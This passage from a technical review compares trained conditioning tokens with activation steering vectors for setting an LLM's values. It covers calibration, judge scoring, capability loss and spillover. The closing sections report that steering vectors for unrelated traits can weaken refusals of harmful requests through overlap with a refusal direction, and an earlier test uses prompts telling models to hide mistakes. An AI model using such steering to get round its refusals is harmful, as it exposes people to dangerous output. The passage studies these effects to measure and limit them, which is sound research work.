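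The comparison favours the tokens in several ways. VADER supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the fine-tuned models were trained on the same scale used to evaluate them. The steering vectors came from strongly positive and strongly negative sentences, which could also differ in topic, and Masoudian and colleagues describe no step for fitting the multiplier to the measured sentiment. Fitting it might have improved the results, although a correlation of 0.18 or less leaves little room for improvement through rescaling. The token version also labelled the surrounding sentences, so its advantage over written numbers can't be attributed to format alone.

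OSS-120B, the largest model prompted, usually put the sentences in the right order but was poorly calibrated. Its correlation with the target was 0.79, higher than for either small model with tokens, but its error was 0.30. It probably missed the requested level because a prompt that asks for "0.4" doesn't explain what VADER counts as 0.4.

Tokens also need training examples at every level. The trained models had larger errors when the target was strongly negative, and only 0.3% of the training stories were negative overall. An operator's "loyalty 5" token would probably also be less accurate if few replies in the training data were that loyal.

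### A coefficient that depends on the activation

Steering can account for different starting points if the software recalculates the coefficient from each activation. ConVA does this to push an activation up to a threshold. Yuan and colleagues developed a version that can move the activation in either direction, for requests such as "80% utilitarian, 20% deontological". Utilitarian reasoning judges an action by its overall consequences, and deontological reasoning by duties and rules.

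They first looked for layers in which the same attention heads carry information about both utilitarianism and deontology, but different MLP units respond to each. They then blocked the signal from those heads to the units specific to one framework, which pushed the model towards the other, and recorded its activations. From these they extracted two directions per layer, u for utilitarianism and d for deontology. The direction u is the one along which the utilitarian activations vary most relative to the deontological ones, and d is defined the same way with the two sets of activations swapped.

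The software then treats the activation h as if it were voting for the two frameworks, with scores k(u·h) and k(d·h), where k sets the scale. It wants the softmax of these scores, which turns them into shares that add up to one, to equal the requested shares α_U and α_D. With a = d − u, the smallest change to h that achieves this is

Δh = [ (1/k) · ln(α_D/α_U) − a·h ] / ‖a‖² × a

For a two-dimensional example, let u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1) and k = 1, and request 80% utilitarian:

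| Activation | Utilitarian share before | Change Δh | Utilitarian share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 27% | (1.19, −1.19) | 80% |
| (2, 0.5) | 82% | (−0.06, 0.06) | 80% |

The formula brings both activations to the requested share at the layer where it acts, even though they started at different points. Later layers can still change the result, so the answers need testing.

Yuan and colleagues tested requests from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Averaging their published deviations over the 11 requests gives these mean errors, in percentage points:

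| Control | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the two weights | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Steering selected attention heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Steering the best single layer | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Full method | 2.2 | 4.7 |

All three steering methods used the same formula for the coefficient, so the formula alone doesn't produce good calibration, and the directions and layers also matter. When Yuan and colleagues extracted the directions for Llama with another statistical technique, the model still scored 85% utilitarian when the target was 0%. The blocking step, used alone to make Vicuna more utilitarian, instead lowered its utilitarian score from 81% to 61%.

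Yuan and colleagues' figures suggest that Llama swings sharply from low to high as the requested amount rises, although they call it largely insensitive to the prompt. Requests for 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% produced 3%, 10%, 37%, 76% and 91%. A developer could correct for this with a lookup table, for example by asking for 50% when the target is 37%. The same correction works for a steering coefficient or a trained token, provided that the measured amount rises steadily with the setting. It corrects only the average, so differences between individual questions remain.

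The prompt makes the model name its perspective after the words "From a", and these percentages are based on the relative probabilities of the two names at that point. They don't measure how utilitarian the rest of the reasoning is. Yuan and colleagues also counted the answers that named each framework, and the two measures agreed to within about one percentage point on average. So a score of 50% can mean that half of the answers are utilitarian and half are deontological, with no single answer balancing the two. For the operator, a chatbot that sides with the friend in half of its conversations is very different from one that weighs both sides in every conversation.

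The low errors are still good evidence that steering can be well calibrated on average when the developer designs it to be. But the experiment included no trained token, and the steering in Masoudian and colleagues' comparison was not designed for calibration, so neither study shows which control would be more precise if both were designed with equal care.

### Asking for degrees in words

Kim and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how strongly models can express a value. Their prompts tell the model that it is a person who "strongly values", "slightly values", "slightly rejects" or "strongly rejects" something, which the prompt either names or describes. The researchers asked each model 500 questions and scored the answers from −10 to 10. The four levels are relative to each value's own range, so the study tests whether stronger requests have stronger effects, but doesn't compare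 a requested number with a measured one.

The same wording shifted some models much more than others. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved little, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value, while Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 moved a lot in both directions. The size of the shift also depended on the value. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower, while security started high in many models and so had more room to fall than to rise. In a separate test, benevolence averaged 6.5 with positive prompts and −3.3 with negative ones. Conformity averaged 7.1 and 4.7, which means the answers still supported it when the model was supposed to reject it.

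Kim and colleagues also tried to convey the intended strength of a value through examples. They gave the model three short texts that people and language models had scored at about that strength, and asked it to infer the user's values from them. This made the largest shifts smaller. It may suit an operator who wants moderate settings, but it reduces the available range.

Adverbs are an unreliable way to control intensity, even for sentiment. When Masoudian and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for stories with positive, negative or neutral endings, adding "very" barely changed the sentiment scores. The endings also leaned towards the positive and seldom reached the extremes.

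In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, Kim and colleagues replaced the prompt with steering vectors for Schwartz's values and tried coefficients from −10 to 10. Even the largest shifts in each direction were limited. They also trained a small network to turn a representation of a value into either a soft prompt (a set of input vectors that correspond to no words) or a constant that shifts the model's activations. The effect was weak here too. These results cover only one model and one version of each technique, but they show that a method that allows fine adjustments may still change a model's values only within a very small range.

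### How far to trust the scores

No control can be shown to be more precise than the method that scores its output. Because models disagree so much when they rate texts directly, Kim and colleagues had a judge model, Gemma 3 27B, rank each answer among five reference texts with known scores. They repeated this three times with different reference texts and chose the score that made the rankings most probable. In the simplest case of one reference text, the probability that the judge ranks the answer higher is

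P = e^θ / (e^θ + e^s)

where θ is the answer's score and s is the reference text's score. The method therefore needs only relative judgements, on which models agree better. When several models scored the same text directly, their highest and lowest scores were 7.1 points apart on average. With rankings, the gap shrank to 2.8 points. Rewording the judge's instructions changed a direct rating by 3.6 points and a ranking score by 2.3.

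Comparisons with people suggest a similar margin. The reference texts' scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by single models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. When people chose which of two texts better expressed a value, the evaluator agreed with them 85.3% of the time. Its scores for the two texts differed by an average of 6.4 points when it agreed with people and 2.8 points when it didn't. When people sorted texts into six ordered bands, the evaluator chose the same band 60.8% of the time and was within one band 86.7% of the time.

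A score of this kind can separate strong support for loyalty from mild support in most answers, but it isn't precise enough to reliably tell a 6 from a 7. Averaging over hundreds of answers reduces random errors, so small differences between averages can be real, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias in the judge. The judge, Gemma 3, was also one of the ten models tested, and one of the most steerable. Its result could be inflated if it detects a value more easily when thewording resembles its own. Kim and colleagues found only modest differences when they swapped the judge, though they checked this on answers without steering.

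Training can also fit a control to the quirks of the model that scores it. Lee and colleagues rescored every method's answers with reward models not used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, but the results of an older method, Rewards-in-Context, fell sharply. That method writes the target rewards into the prompt and fine-tunes the model on replies that received them, so it appears to have been tuned more to particular reward models than to harmlessness and helpfulness. The same could be true of Masoudian and colleagues' tokens, since VADER misses implied sentiment. Eight people compared the Gemma model's sentences with those of another model trained on the same tokens, and found that neither sentence matched the target in only 12.4% of cases. This suggests that the tokens changed the sentiment itself as well as VADER's score. Nobody checked the steered sentences this way.

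The operator should therefore test a loyalty control with a scorer that had no role in building it, and have people read some of the answers at each setting. Even then, the scores for two values may not share a scale. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each value, so an answer that scores 6 for loyalty and 4 for fairness doesn't necessarily put loyalty first. The operator has to check what the chatbot advises when the two values conflict.

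## Side effects on capabilities and fluency

A loyalty control can work as intended and still make the chatbot worse at other things. The chatbot may start to repeat itself when giving advice, or get the total wrong when a user asks for help with a tax form in the same conversation. Researchers check for such losses with tests that have right answers, such as MMLU, and with measures of fluency, such as perplexity or a judge model's rating. They have run many of these tests on steering vectors but far fewer on trained tokens. When the experiments on vectors also include a control applied through the input, that control is a prompt rather than a trained token.

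### Why either control could do harm

Training fits each layer to the activations that the layers below it normally produce. A steering vector can push activations far outside that range, even when the added step is small compared with the activation's length. Suppose activations in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream have a typical length of r and vary equally around zero in every direction. Their standard deviation along any one direction is then r/√4096, or r/64. A step of 0.2r, the largest that Yu and colleagues allowed, typically changes the activation's length by about 2% but moves it 12.8 standard deviations along the steering direction.

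Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions found from contrastive texts probably have more variation than most, so the true figure should be smaller. Distance is also an imperfect predictor of damage, since Yu and colleagues found only small losses on MMLU within their range.

A trained-in code largely avoids this problem because the model had the code in its input during training. Its side effects come from the training. One set of weights has to produce both loyal and disloyal replies, which takes up some of the model's capacity, and some of the training text may be of poor quality. Further training can also weaken skills that the new data don't exercise. These side effects remain even when the code is absent, whereas those of a vector or a learned input embedding occur only when it is in use.

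A model can be trained on poor text without giving poor answers if a token marks that text as poor. For example, a model trained with Quark produced more fluent text when its training data included the worse replies as well as the best ones.

### Twenty-three methods under the same tests

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods with a test suite called SteerScope. Nineteen methods act on activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, none of which uses a trained conditioning token. They tested the methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The targets were 500 concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder features, so few of them resemble a value. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of replies to the same instructions, one with the concept and one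 without.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly an answer expresses the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, and eleven measure side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the question
- knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, easy mathematics problems and instruction following
- truthfulness and two forms of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones

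The remaining metrics measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much data a method needs, and how much its results depend on the examples used.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σⱼ (loss on metric j / range of metric j)

An average like this can be small even when the loss on one benchmark is serious. If MMLU accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.01.

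On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompt also had a larger composite side effect. That prompt used an instruction that another language model wrote for each concept. A-PSR, the method from "Steer Like the LLM", was one of the strongest competitors. It learns directions for all layers and varies its strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Side effects generally grew as the steering became stronger. Methods that learn their intervention by gradient descent tended to do better than those that compute a direction from activation statistics, such as the ordinary difference of means.

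Yang and colleagues weighted the eleven metrics equally, which could have decided this result, so they repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every possible weighting was equally likely, no other method had both a stronger effect and a smaller composite than the prompt in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. An operator who cares mainly about one capability might therefore find a vector that beats the prompt on both measures.

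Steering may also still be useful at high strengths. A-PSR expressed the concept more than the prompt did, though with larger side effects, and the prompt had no strength setting that could be raised to increase its effect.

Some of the measured decline in quality followed from the instructions. Those for the example replies asked for the concept even if the meaning was not fully coherent, and the prompts told the model to bring it in even when it didn't answer the question. Loyalty is relevant to a question about a friend's theft, so steering toward loyalty should reduce relevance less there. The choice of layer may also have mattered, since the single-layer methods all acted at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one.

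Weak steering with some vectors slightly raised the smaller model's MMLU accuracy, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The side effect therefore depended on the vector's direction as well as its size.

### The same effect with less fluent text

Yang and colleagues also chose each method's strength using English questions and then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of the smaller model's results as changes from the unsteered model in the same language. All scales run from 0 to 2.

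| Method | Concept gain: English | Concept gain: other languages | Relevance loss: English | Relevance loss: other languages | Fluency loss: English | Fluency loss: other languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
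| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

An answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of its scores for concept, relevance and fluency. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. Retention is the gain in overall score in the other languages divided by the gain in English.

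Steering with the difference of means changed the concept score by the same amount in every language, but it reduced fluency more than twice as much outside English. An operator who checked only whether the answers became more loyal would miss the fluency loss. FLAS, which uses a separate network to move activations in several steps, instead lost more than half of its effect on the concept outside English. Of the 13 methods in the full comparison, which includes prompting and fine-tuning, 11 reduced relevance more outside English and 9 reduced fluency more.

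Of these methods, LoRA is the most similar to training with conditioning tokens because it also changes the model through training. But it was trained only on replies that contained the concept, with no token to distinguish them from other replies, so its performance losses are a poor estimate of those from conditional training.

The data tests compared training sets of 6, 12, 36 and 72 texts per concept with the full set of 144. The difference of means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their overall gain with only a few texts, while A-PSR, FLAS and LoRA needed more. Each share is relative to the method's own gain, which was small for the difference of means. HyperSteer trains one network on all the concepts together to produce their vectors, so it learns from more data than the number of texts per concept suggests.

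### How much steering a capability budget allows

An operator might prefer to decide in advance how much capability to give up. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this with contrastive activation addition on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and the seven behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues. The study has no input control. Its procedure separates choosing a setting from testing it:

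1. Build the vectors, and choose the layer where they change the behaviour most on validation questions.
2. At that layer, try coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
3. Keep the coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour, provided that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stays within the budget on all three tests.
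4. Fix the setting and test it on new questions.

With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases for each budget:

| Permitted loss in accuracy | Cases where any steering was allowed | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

To pass, a setting had to change the behaviour reliably and again stay within the budget. Settings that failed usually did so by exceeding the budget. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 kept their losses within the limit.

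Whether a setting meets the strict budget depends partly on the size of the tests. Suppose steering turns 2% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the confidence interval runs from about −1 to +1 point, which puts the setting at the limit. Raj warns that low survival at 1 point may reflect cautious intervals as well as real losses. The layer choice also ignored capability, which may have used up some of the budget.

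Settings chosen under the 3-point budget did worse on tests that the budget didn't cover. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and the rise was closely related to the size of the steering step. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by 10.2 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, so each answer counted for 1.6 points, and the fall was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. But the average loss is large enough to justify including multi-step reasoning in the budget from the start.

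Multiple-choice tests also miss answers that never end, a basic failure of fluency. Raj generated 288 sets of open-ended answers, each with negative steering, no steering and positive steering, and reran the unfinished ones with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Twelve sets still contained an unfinished answer. All twelve came from Llama 3.1, seven from steering against refusal and five from steering towards hallucination.

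### Leaving some activations alone

The gate in Jin and colleagues' ConVA determines whether to steer at all for each question. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) instead determines this separately for each token.

Their method first trains a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers. Let ρ be an activation's position along the classifier's direction, and m the boundary between the two classes. The study compares three rules for the new position ρ′:

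- Fixed: ρ′ = ρ + c for every token.
- Target: ρ′ = s if ρ is below m. Otherwise nothing changes.
- Mirror: ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ) if ρ is below m. Otherwise nothing changes.

With m = 0, c = 2, s = 3 and α = 1, the rules have these effects:

| Position before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The target and mirror rules both leave the last activation unchanged. They differ most just below the boundary, where the step is 3.1 under the target rule and 0.2 under the mirror rule.

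Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B with a system prompt that told the model to hide a mistake or to dismiss a user's distress. Steering had to overcome this prompt. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with the following averages for Llama:

| Prompt and steering | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
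| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt, target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

The answers stayed fairly coherent under all three rules, but fixed steering lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of general chat ability, even at the strengths in the table. At higher strengths, the scores collapsed. The mirror rule preserved capability best. The target rule also preserved it in three of the four combinations of model and trait, but it lowered scores when used to steer Llama towards honesty.

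Herbster and colleagues attribute this exception to where the activations from ordinary text lie. In Llama, activations from neutral questions lie near or below the honesty boundary, so the target rule classifies them as dishonest and moves them all the way to s. The best setting put s 36 standard deviations above the mean for honest answers. These standard deviations are for averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. The mirror rule, by contrast, makes only a small change to a neutral activation just below the boundary.

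The mirror rule also restored less honesty than the target rule, 62 points compared with 77. Part of the mirror rule's advantage may come from steering less, and a comparison at equal honesty would show how much.

Fixed steering also led to the most repetition in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 conversations about concealed failures for 5 turns and 40 about emotional distress for 10 turns, with a second copy of the model playing the user. They counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn. Such sentences also become more common as unsteered conversations go on. The mirror rule added the least repetition and the target rule the second least. Coherence fell over the 10 turns only with fixed steering. At high coefficients, fixed steering towards compassion also lengthened single answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

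### Spending a limited number of interventions

Another way to limit the damage is to fix the share of generated tokens that the software may steer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, kept the direction and strength the same and changed only which tokens received the vector. One of their two methods, CFP, steers the tokens whose activations lie furthest from the target behaviour. The other, CLABS, also takes account of the preceding tokens and steers each new one with probability

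p = p₀ + κₚe + κᵢē

limited to between 0 and 1. Here e is the current shortfall from the desired position, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the other symbols are constants. With p₀ = 0.3, κₚ = 0.2 and κᵢ = 0.3, a shortfall of 1 after a good stretch (ē = 0.1) gives a probability of 0.53. After a long poor stretch (ē = 1), the same shortfall gives 0.80.

To measure the cost, Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Two judge models compared each answer with the unsteered one:

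| Control | Perplexity | Share of distinct word pairs | Preferred to no steering (two judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.91 | – |
| Prompt | 23.5 | 0.90 | 42%, 46% |
| Vector at every token | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43%, 45% |
| Vector at a random half of tokens | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50%, 52% |
| CFP, half of tokens | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57%, 56% |
| CLABS, half of tokens | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56%, 56% |

Steering only a well-chosen half of the tokens avoided nearly all of the rise in perplexity and kept most of the intended effect. In separate tests with fear and sadness as targets, CLABS at a moderate budget achieved 89% to 92% of the change produced by steering every token. Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering likewise did less harm when it steered fewer tokens.

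Both selective methods also changed the target behaviour more than the prompt did, except at the smallest budgets. This does not necessarily contradict SteerScope, because Yang and colleagues tested neither method, and Eshraghi and colleagues measured the quality of the answers but not knowledge or mathematics. The prompt may also have been at a disadvantage, because Eshraghi and colleagues describe their models as base models, and a model without instruction tuning would follow a written instruction less reliably.

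### What is known about trained tokens

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak and colleagues (2023) is the best-known early test of how conditioning tokens used in pretraining affect capability. They trained small models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on text in which a "good" or "bad" token marked each stretch according to an automatic score. They then gave the models the "good" token when generating text. In tests on toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code, this cut the rate of undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. The models' performance on downstream tasks stayed close to that of ordinarily pretrained models, both before and after fine-tuning for those tasks.

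A loss of capacity could have been especially visible in models that small, so the result is evidence that a simple pair of tokens doesn't greatly reduce performance. It doesn't show how several values with five levels each would affect performance, or what happens when a developer adds the tokens to a model that has already finished training.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a special token to flag harmful passages while pretraining models with 1.7 billion parameters, so that the software could steer generation away from such text. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no reported loss on general tasks. The same recipe also filtered the data, rewrote unsafe text and added examples of refusals, so we can't tell from these results how much the tag alone affected safety or general performance.

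Published figures from different studies don't reliably show whether conditioning tokens or steering vectors harm fluency more. Perplexity rose by about 11% with Quark's best reward token and by 79% when Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token, but the two studies used different models and prompts, and Quark's training limited how far the model could move from its original predictions. The steering method CLABS raised perplexity by only 4%, so a different steering method could be enough to make vectors look less harmful than tokens.

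None of these studies compares a trained value token and a steering vector on the same capability tests with the same model. A fair experiment would adjust both methods to produce the same measured loyalty, then test the model on questions about the friend and on unrelated tasks. It would also need a second copy of the model, trained on the same replies without the token. Otherwise, any skill the model lost through the extra training would look like a side effect of the token.

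## Unintended changes to other values and to safety behaviour

A control meant to adjust a chatbot's loyalty might also make it defer more to employers, flatter the user or stop refusing dangerous requests. Capability tests won't detect these side effects, because the chatbot can remain fluent and good at arithmetic. The right remedy depends on the cause.

### Three causes of spillover

Some values overlap in meaning. Loyalty to a friend overlaps with benevolence, for example, so even a control that targeted loyalty perfectly would raise benevolence scores. Better data can't remove this effect without also removing some of the loyalty.

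Labels and contrastive pairs can also mix two separate attributes. Suppose a developer has 500 loyal replies and 500 others, and 80% of the loyal replies are warm in tone, compared with 30% of the others. A model that learns these frequencies exactly will write warm replies 80% of the time after the "loyal" token and 30% of the time after the other token. If the developer builds a steering vector from the same replies, the vector will also change warmth. For example, if one coordinate of the activations is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for any other, it averages 0.8 for the loyal replies and 0.3 for the rest, so the vector raises it by 0.5 at a coefficient of 1. Balancing warmth across the two groups removes this difference from both the token and the vector.

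Overlap between the model's internal representations is a third possible cause. A model may represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions (superposition), which would make the directions of some unrelated features overlap. Suppose a later layer detects reasons to refuse from the activation's component along a unit vector r. Adding αv changes that component by α(v·r). If v·r is −0.1 and α is 5, the component falls by 0.5, even if none of the contrastive pairs involved refusal.

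Conditional training offers some protection against this third cause. A token that weakened refusals would raise the loss on every training example where the reply is a refusal, whereas computing a steering vector as a difference of means involves no such check. The protection is limited to what the training data covers, so a loyalty dataset with no dangerous requests provides none.

Comparing models and datasets helps distinguish the causes of spillover. Spillover between related values should appear in most models, and spillover from mixed labels should shrink when the developer balances the data. If the same data produce opposite side effects in two models, the effects more likely come from the models' representations.

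### Whether steering vectors form the value circle

If the spillover came mainly from related values, Schwartz's circle would predict most of it. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this with 200 questions for each of their 20 values. Each question had one answer that expressed the value and one neutral answer. They built vectors with seven methods, subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each, and compared the similarity of each of the 190 pairs with the circle's predictions. The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows how much more often the base model chose the answer that expressed the target value, in percentage points.

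| Method | Match to circle: base model | Match to circle: instruction-tuned | Gain on target value (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Sparse-autoencoder features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
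| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

SAS, contrastive activation addition, SphericalSteer and ODESteer use differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer. BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer search for any change that makes the model prefer the right answer. Their vectors show almost no trace of the circle, although BiPO and OPT steered this model nearly as well.

Even the best match, a correlation of 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity. The match improved with model size (from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one, with contrastive activation addition), but it was weaker after instruction tuning, and operators mostly deploy instruction-tuned models.

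Mixed labels may also explain part of the pattern. Most of the texts were arguments that people had labelled with one or more values. If many arguments are labelled with both benevolence and universalism, the two vectors will resemble each other because they share examples. Abootorabi and colleagues rebuilt the data to favour arguments with a single label, which then made up about half of the set. The correlation for contrastive activation addition fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama 3.1 8B, but the gap between the two families of methods remained. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, so the change of sample probably explains some of the drop.

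Abootorabi and colleagues then steered towards each value and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19. They report that steering raises compatible values and suppresses opposing ones, but this holds only after correcting for vectors that raise accuracy on everything and values that are easy to raise. They do this by subtracting each vector's average effect and each value's average change. For example, if steering towards benevolence raised universalism by 9 points and power by 3, and the expected rise from these averages was 6 for each, the corrected effects would be +3 and −3, so power would count as suppressed even though it rose.

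With this correction, the methods based on activation differences mostly had weaker effects on values further around the circle from the target. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline and 0 is no pattern, they scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen. The other three methods scored 0.20 or less on Qwen and below 0 on Llama. However, contrastive activation addition, SAS and SphericalSteer moved the target value much more on Llama (by 18 to 20 points, compared with 6 to 8 for the rest), so some of their clearer pattern may come from stronger steering.

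When a vector's effects match the circle well, spillover is more predictable but no smaller. The operator, who wants to raise one neighbouring value and lower the other, might prefer a vector whose effects don't follow the circle. Conditional training also learns from outputs, as BiPO and OPT do, so the circle may not predict well what a value token changes. This is only a guess, because the experiment included no input control.

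### Side effects among 67 behaviours

The circle covers only values, but a loyalty vector could also change how long the answers are or how readily the chatbot admits doubt. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects across 67 behaviours, including conciseness, initiative and refusal. They used difference-of-means vectors on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They applied each vector at five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

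Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a reliable side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per vector. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of coefficients. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause these effects.

Vectors tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. An operator could therefore see several side effects that are all part of one shift towards longer answers. When Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, roughly half of the reliable effects stayed about the same.

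Many side effects also depended on which of the two behaviours was the target. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with reliable effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant that Ong and colleagues tried explained 23%.

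### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasts avoid this limitation by using different vectors for causing a behaviour and for detecting it. They need only ordinary, unsteered answers:

1. Collect between 1,300 and 2,000 answers from the model, and have the judge score them for every behaviour.
2. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the score from the activations at a later layer.
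3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the layer where steering will take place.
4. For a steering vector vᵢ, calculate the forecast

forecast of i's effect on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

W maps the steering vector forward by four or five layers, and the dot product measures how far the result points in the probe's direction. A positive forecast means steering should strengthen behaviour j.

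In an invented two-dimensional example, the vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and its probe is (1, −0.5), the vector for uncertainty is (0, 1) and its probe is (0.5, 1), and W doubles the first coordinate:

| Steering towards | Vector after W | Forecast for thoroughness | Forecast for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1 |

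The forecasts for the two steering vectors are +1 in one direction and −0.5 in the other, although the vectors' cosine similarity of 0 would suggest no interaction.

Among the 10% of side effects with the largest forecasts, the predicted sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts were less good at ranking everything a vector would change. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. How sensitive a behaviour had been to other vectors was a better predictor of which behaviours would change most, but measuring this requires steering with those vectors first.

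The tests covered only behaviours that the probes could detect well, and the scores depend on the judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the first judge's ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours. Forecasts of this quality can help the operator decide which side effects to test for, but they can't replace the tests.

### Weaker refusals with reasoning intact

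Losing the ability to refuse dangerous requests would be a more serious side effect than a change of style. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive activation addition on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors targeted traits unrelated to refusal, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. The study measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, with and without two simple attacks.

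Depending on the trait, steering raised the rate of unsafe answers by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without an attack, changes were usually below 15 points, but a self-awareness vector raised the rate from 4% to 42% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A lower rate isn't always an improvement, because one vector that lowered it also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

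Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap with a "refusal direction", the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Under one of the attacks, vectors that pointed against this direction made the models less safe. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, and close to zero in the smallest.

In the five larger models, removing the overlapping part of each vector shrank the average change in unsafe answers by only 15% to 25%, so the overlap is only part of the cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may recreate the removed part.

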